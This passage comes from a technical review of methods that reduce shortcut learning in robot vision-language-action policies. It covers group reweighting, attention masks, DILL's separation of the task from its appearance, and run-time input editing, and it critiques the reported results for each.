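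where Lᵢ is the average loss in group i. This makes a few exceptions count as much as thousands of ordinary pictures. It requires group labels and at least some examples of every combination that matters. It also loses much of its effect when a large model can memorise every training picture, since all the group losses then approach zero.

Invariant risk minimisation assumes that the data come from several environments in which the spurious correlation varies in strength. Suppose the cow and camel pictures come from two farms, and the background predicts the animal less reliably at one of them. The best weight for the background then differs between the farms, while the best weight for shape stays the same. The method searches for a representation on which a single classifier is best in every environment, so it favours shape. If the background were equally reliable at both farms, the method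 would have no basis for rejecting it.

Last-layer retraining assumes that an ordinarily trained network has already learned to detect the object but gives the background too much weight. Developers retrain only the final layer, using a smaller dataset in which the groups are balanced. This takes little compute, and when it works, it shows that the network could already recognise the object and that the fault was in the weighting.

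Roder and Schweighofer tested two of these methods on Waterbirds, with and without birds on the "wrong" background in the training data:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, some exceptions | Worst-group accuracy, no exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |

Both methods helped when the data contained exceptions and did worse than ordinary training when it contained none. Without exceptions, the background in the retraining data predicted the label as well as the bird did, so last-layer retraining could do poorly even if the network had learned what birds look like.

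Xing and colleagues' original two-camera recordings contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation either, so Group DRO has no such examples to weight more heavily and invariant risk minimisation has no variation to use. To remove such a shortcut, developers need new data or other information about which cues to ignore.

### Supervising attention with masks

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) supplies that information as masks. People click on the objects and regions that matter in a few frames, and existing software extends these labels through the recording. A small network learns from these examples to predict a mask for any image and instruction. The mask marks the robot, the objects it must handle and other regions that affect the action.

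During fine-tuning, an extra loss compares the mask with the policy's attention, the weights that control how much information the policy takes from each part of the image. If aᵢ is the attention to image patch i and wᵢ is the mask's value there, the loss for one image is

Σᵢ (aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ − wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ)²

The loss is zero when attention is distributed in proportion to the mask. Dividing by the sums makes the loss independent of the total amount of attention.

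The attention loss can interfere with learning the movements. Let g be the gradient of the action loss and h the gradient of the attention loss. When the two conflict, meaning that h · g is negative, training replaces h with

h − (h · g / ‖g‖²) g

which removes the part of h that opposes g. This happened in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps. Sun and colleagues treat the count as evidence of frequent conflict, but two unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time anyway. The better evidence is that training became unstable without the correction.

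They tested the method on eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations each. In the out-of-distribution tests, they put three to five irrelevant objects on the table, in random places and with random materials. On the Coffee task, π0.5's success rate in these scenes rose from 58% with ordinary fine-tuning to 85% with the attention loss. It hardly changed in the original scenes, rising from 90% to 92%. Averages over all eight tasks show a similar pattern:

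| π0.5 | Original scenes | Scenes with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.8% | 41.1% |
| With the attention loss | 88.4% | 71.4% |

The other three models in the study, SmolVLA, OpenVLA and Motus, also improved on every task with distractors.

Sun and colleagues report an even larger improvement in how well attention overlaps with masks that a human expert drew. In scenes with distractors, the overlap rose from 0.159 to 0.916 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the method trains attention to match masks of this kind, so a high overlap shows only that the training worked, and the independent evidence comes from the success rates.

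The overlap score also predicts success poorly. With ordinary fine-tuning, it was almost as low in the original scenes (0.170) as in those with distractors, yet π0.5 succeeded twice as often in the original scenes. One reason may be that information moves between patches inside the network. By the time the policy attends to the patch that shows a mug, that patch can also carry information about the wall, so a policy that attends to the mug may still be influenced by the wall.

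The gains also appeared on a real robot arm, where Sun and colleagues ran 30 trials per condition on each of five tasks. π0.5's average success rate rose from 27% to 53% with distractors and from 60% to 69% without them. On one task, folding cloth next to unfamiliar socks, successes rose only from 14 to 17, which could easily be chance.

Both versions learned from the same demonstrations, so extra demonstrations can't explain these results. But the masks add human knowledge, and the attention loss made the policy learn some of the longer tasks faster, so part of the gain may come from getting further in the same number of training steps. Faster learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gain was about five times as large with distractors as without them. Training with deliberately misplaced masks would help test whether restricting attention is useful in itself or only when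 the masks are right.

Even if the masks work by directing the policy to the right objects, the experiment doesn't prove that the policy had learned a spurious correlation. The simulated distractors were new to the policy, so no training correlation could have linked them to an action. In one real task, the robot had to put clothes in a cabinet whose right door was closed in every demonstration and open in the test. Both changes are diversity shifts, like the potato in the bowl in *BOSS*. The results suggest that a policy handles such shifts better when it takes less information from irrelevant parts of the image.

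The method adds no computation at run time, but it needs annotated images and may fail when the mask network misidentifies the relevant parts of an image. It also seems unsuited to the two-camera problem, because the mask would keep the bag and the arm, and their shapes in the image reveal the camera's position.

### Separating the task from its appearance

Kim and colleagues address camera cues directly with a method called Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL). It first trains two networks, a task encoder and a domain encoder, on short clips from simulators and Open X-Embodiment. A program alters the clips by changing the viewpoint, background, lighting, image noise and similar conditions. The task encoder learns to give the same clip similar descriptions under two different alterations. The domain encoder learns to give similar descriptions to different clips that have been altered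 in the same way.

For a clip with description z and a matching clip with description z⁺, the loss is

−log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ⁺)/τ)]

Here sim measures similarity, τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity, and the sum runs over the matching clip and the others in the batch. The loss is low when z is much closer to its match than to the other clips.

The two descriptions could still contain the same information, so another loss pushes the combined description towards a normal distribution whose parts are uncorrelated. If the result were exactly normal, zero correlation would mean independence, and the task description would contain no information about the alteration, but in practice the separation is approximate.

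Kim and colleagues then freeze both encoders and use them to train the policy. One part of the policy uses the current image and the instruction to predict the task encoder's description of the next few frames. This prediction is the "lookahead" in the name. A second part describes the current scene, and training discourages it from carrying the domain encoder's information. The policy uses both parts to choose its actions.

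They tested DILL, and versions without some of its components, in Xing and colleagues' LIBERO setting, where five tasks appear only from the left during training and five only from the right. "Middle view" means an unfamiliar camera position halfway between the left and right camera ranges, and "swapped views" means that each task appears from the other group's side.

| Version | Training views | Middle view | Swapped views | Shortcut degree |
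|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68% | 22% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ordinary training, with the altered recordings added | 82% | 10% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Lookahead without separating task from appearance | 76% | 24% | 0% | 0.65 |
| DILL without the second part of the policy | 60% | 44% | 44% | 0.06 |
| DILL without lookahead | 50% | 62% | 62% | 0.03 |
| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 0.05 |

This is much stronger evidence about the cause than a higher success rate alone. With ordinary training, the robot performed the wrong task, the one associated with the camera view, and DILL nearly eliminated that error. DILL also succeeded about as often with swapped views as with the training views, so the camera view seems to cause few of its remaining failures.

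The controls rule out several other explanations. Adding the altered recordings under ordinary training hardly reduced the shortcut, so more data isn't enough. Predicting the future wasn't enough either when the prediction could include the camera's viewpoint. It also wasn't necessary, since the version without it had the lowest shortcut degree. The successful versions all used training that separates the task from its appearance.

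The same pattern appeared on a real robot that had to point at a cup or place a die. In training, red targets were always paired with the left camera and blue ones with the right. When the cameras were swapped, the ordinarily trained policy followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and did the task paired with the camera in 47.2%. DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% and never did the other task. A version that predicted the description of the current frames instead of future ones scored 83.3%, which again suggests that lookahead isn't what removes the shortcut. These real-robot tests had no separate control for the altered recordings.

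DILL's results on LIBERO-Plus are less clear-cut. DILL has no wrist camera, so Kim and colleagues compare it with a version of OpenVLA-OFT that lacks one too. The table also includes the standard OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, with scores from the *LIBERO-Plus* paper.

| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Noise | Lighting | Background | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
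| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 68.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.1% |
| DILL's base model, with the altered recordings | 82.0% | 39.3% | 6.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 10.4% | 49.9% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 57.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, standard | 97.1% | 56.4% | 75.8% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 78.6% |

DILL beats the version without a wrist camera on camera changes and noise, but not on lighting or background. The standard version beats DILL on everything except camera changes. Comparing models with the same cameras is a fair way to test a training method, but someone who only wants a robust robot might gain more by adding a wrist camera.

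The comparison with DILL's base model is better evidence about the method, since both models trained on the altered recordings. But this training came before fine-tuning, and DILL's frozen encoders continued to guide the policy during it. Another control would apply the same alterations to LIBERO's own demonstrations. If ordinary training then matched DILL, the timing of the augmentation would explain much of the difference.

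DILL also succeeded in only 2.9% of LIBERO-Plus trials with reworded instructions, compared with 70.5% for OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera. A policy can pass the swapped-camera test without understanding the instruction, by treating each familiar sentence as a code for a task. Kim and colleagues don't report their base model's score on reworded instructions, so DILL may not have caused this weakness.

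Training the encoders took 273 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and DILL increased the computation needed for fine-tuning by 42%. It adds almost no delay at run time. It mainly requires a list of changes that shouldn't affect the action and software that can produce them. The list doesn't have to be complete. On the real robot, DILL also raised the success rate from 64.0% to 82.0% under changes that weren't on the list, such as moving backgrounds and cast shadows. Kim and colleagues note that it doesn't address shortcuts based on object positions or the wording of instructions.

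### Changing the input at run time

A remedy that doesn't change the trained policy avoids the problem of extra training data. If changing the image makes the policy succeed, the policy must already have had the skill. Vo and colleagues' masking of distractors worked this way, because their policy had never been trained in clutter.

BYOVLA, short for "bring your own VLA", edits only the parts of the image that disturb the policy. It uses a vision-language model to identify regions that are irrelevant to the task, then changes each region slightly and checks whether the policy's action changes. If it does, an image editor removes the object or recolours the background. The check measures the policy's sensitivity directly, which attention maps don't. However, an unfamiliar object can change a policy's output even if the policy has learned no correlation involving that object. The method also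 depends on the vision-language model to judge correctly what is irrelevant, and it adds processing time while the robot is working.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, hide the target instead. Existing software finds the target, tracks it and paints over it. The policy then evaluates both the original image o and the edited image ô. Any action that it still prefers without the target probably comes from the rest of the scene. The method combines the two sets of probabilities as

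new probability of a ∝ π(a | o) · [π(a | o) / π(a | ô)]^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. It makes an action more likely if seeing the target raised its probability, and less likely if seeing the target lowered it.

For example, suppose the target is on the right but the scene resembles recordings in which the arm reached left. With the target visible, the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4. With the target hidden, it gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If α is 1, the new values are 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.45 for "left" and 0.4 · 2 = 0.8 for "right", which rescale to probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. If α is 0.2, "left" remains more likely. The best value of α in Wu and colleagues' tests ranged from 0.2 for π0 to 1.0 for Octo.

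Wu and colleagues' method raised average success in nine simulated tasks from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for Octo and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. On six real tasks, it more than doubled π0's average success, though π0 had only ten demonstrations per task. It also made the real tasks take 24% longer. The method needs access to the policy's action probabilities but not its weights. For policies that output only an action, such as π0, Wu and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 24 sampled actions. The method also needs software that can reliably find the target, which may be difficult in the same clutter that disrupts the policy.

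To motivate their method, Wu and colleagues report that moving a patch of light in the background lowered OpenVLA's performance by 36%, and moving a drawer handle lowered it by 32%. They attribute both drops to spurious correlations. The light is clearly irrelevant to the task, but the drop could also come from unfamiliar lighting. The handle is a weaker example because its position determines the right movement if the robot has to use that drawer. A policy that fails after the handle moves may have memorised the old position or may have trouble reaching the new one. Neither percentage shows what the robot did instead.

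The improvement from contrastive decoding also has a rival explanation. If hiding the target made all actions about equally likely, the formula would amount to raising the original probabilities to the power 1 + α. The policy would then choose its most likely action more often, which could improve performance without correcting any spurious cue. Painting over an irrelevant region of the same size would be a useful control. If the policy improved just as much, the gain would have little to do with the target.
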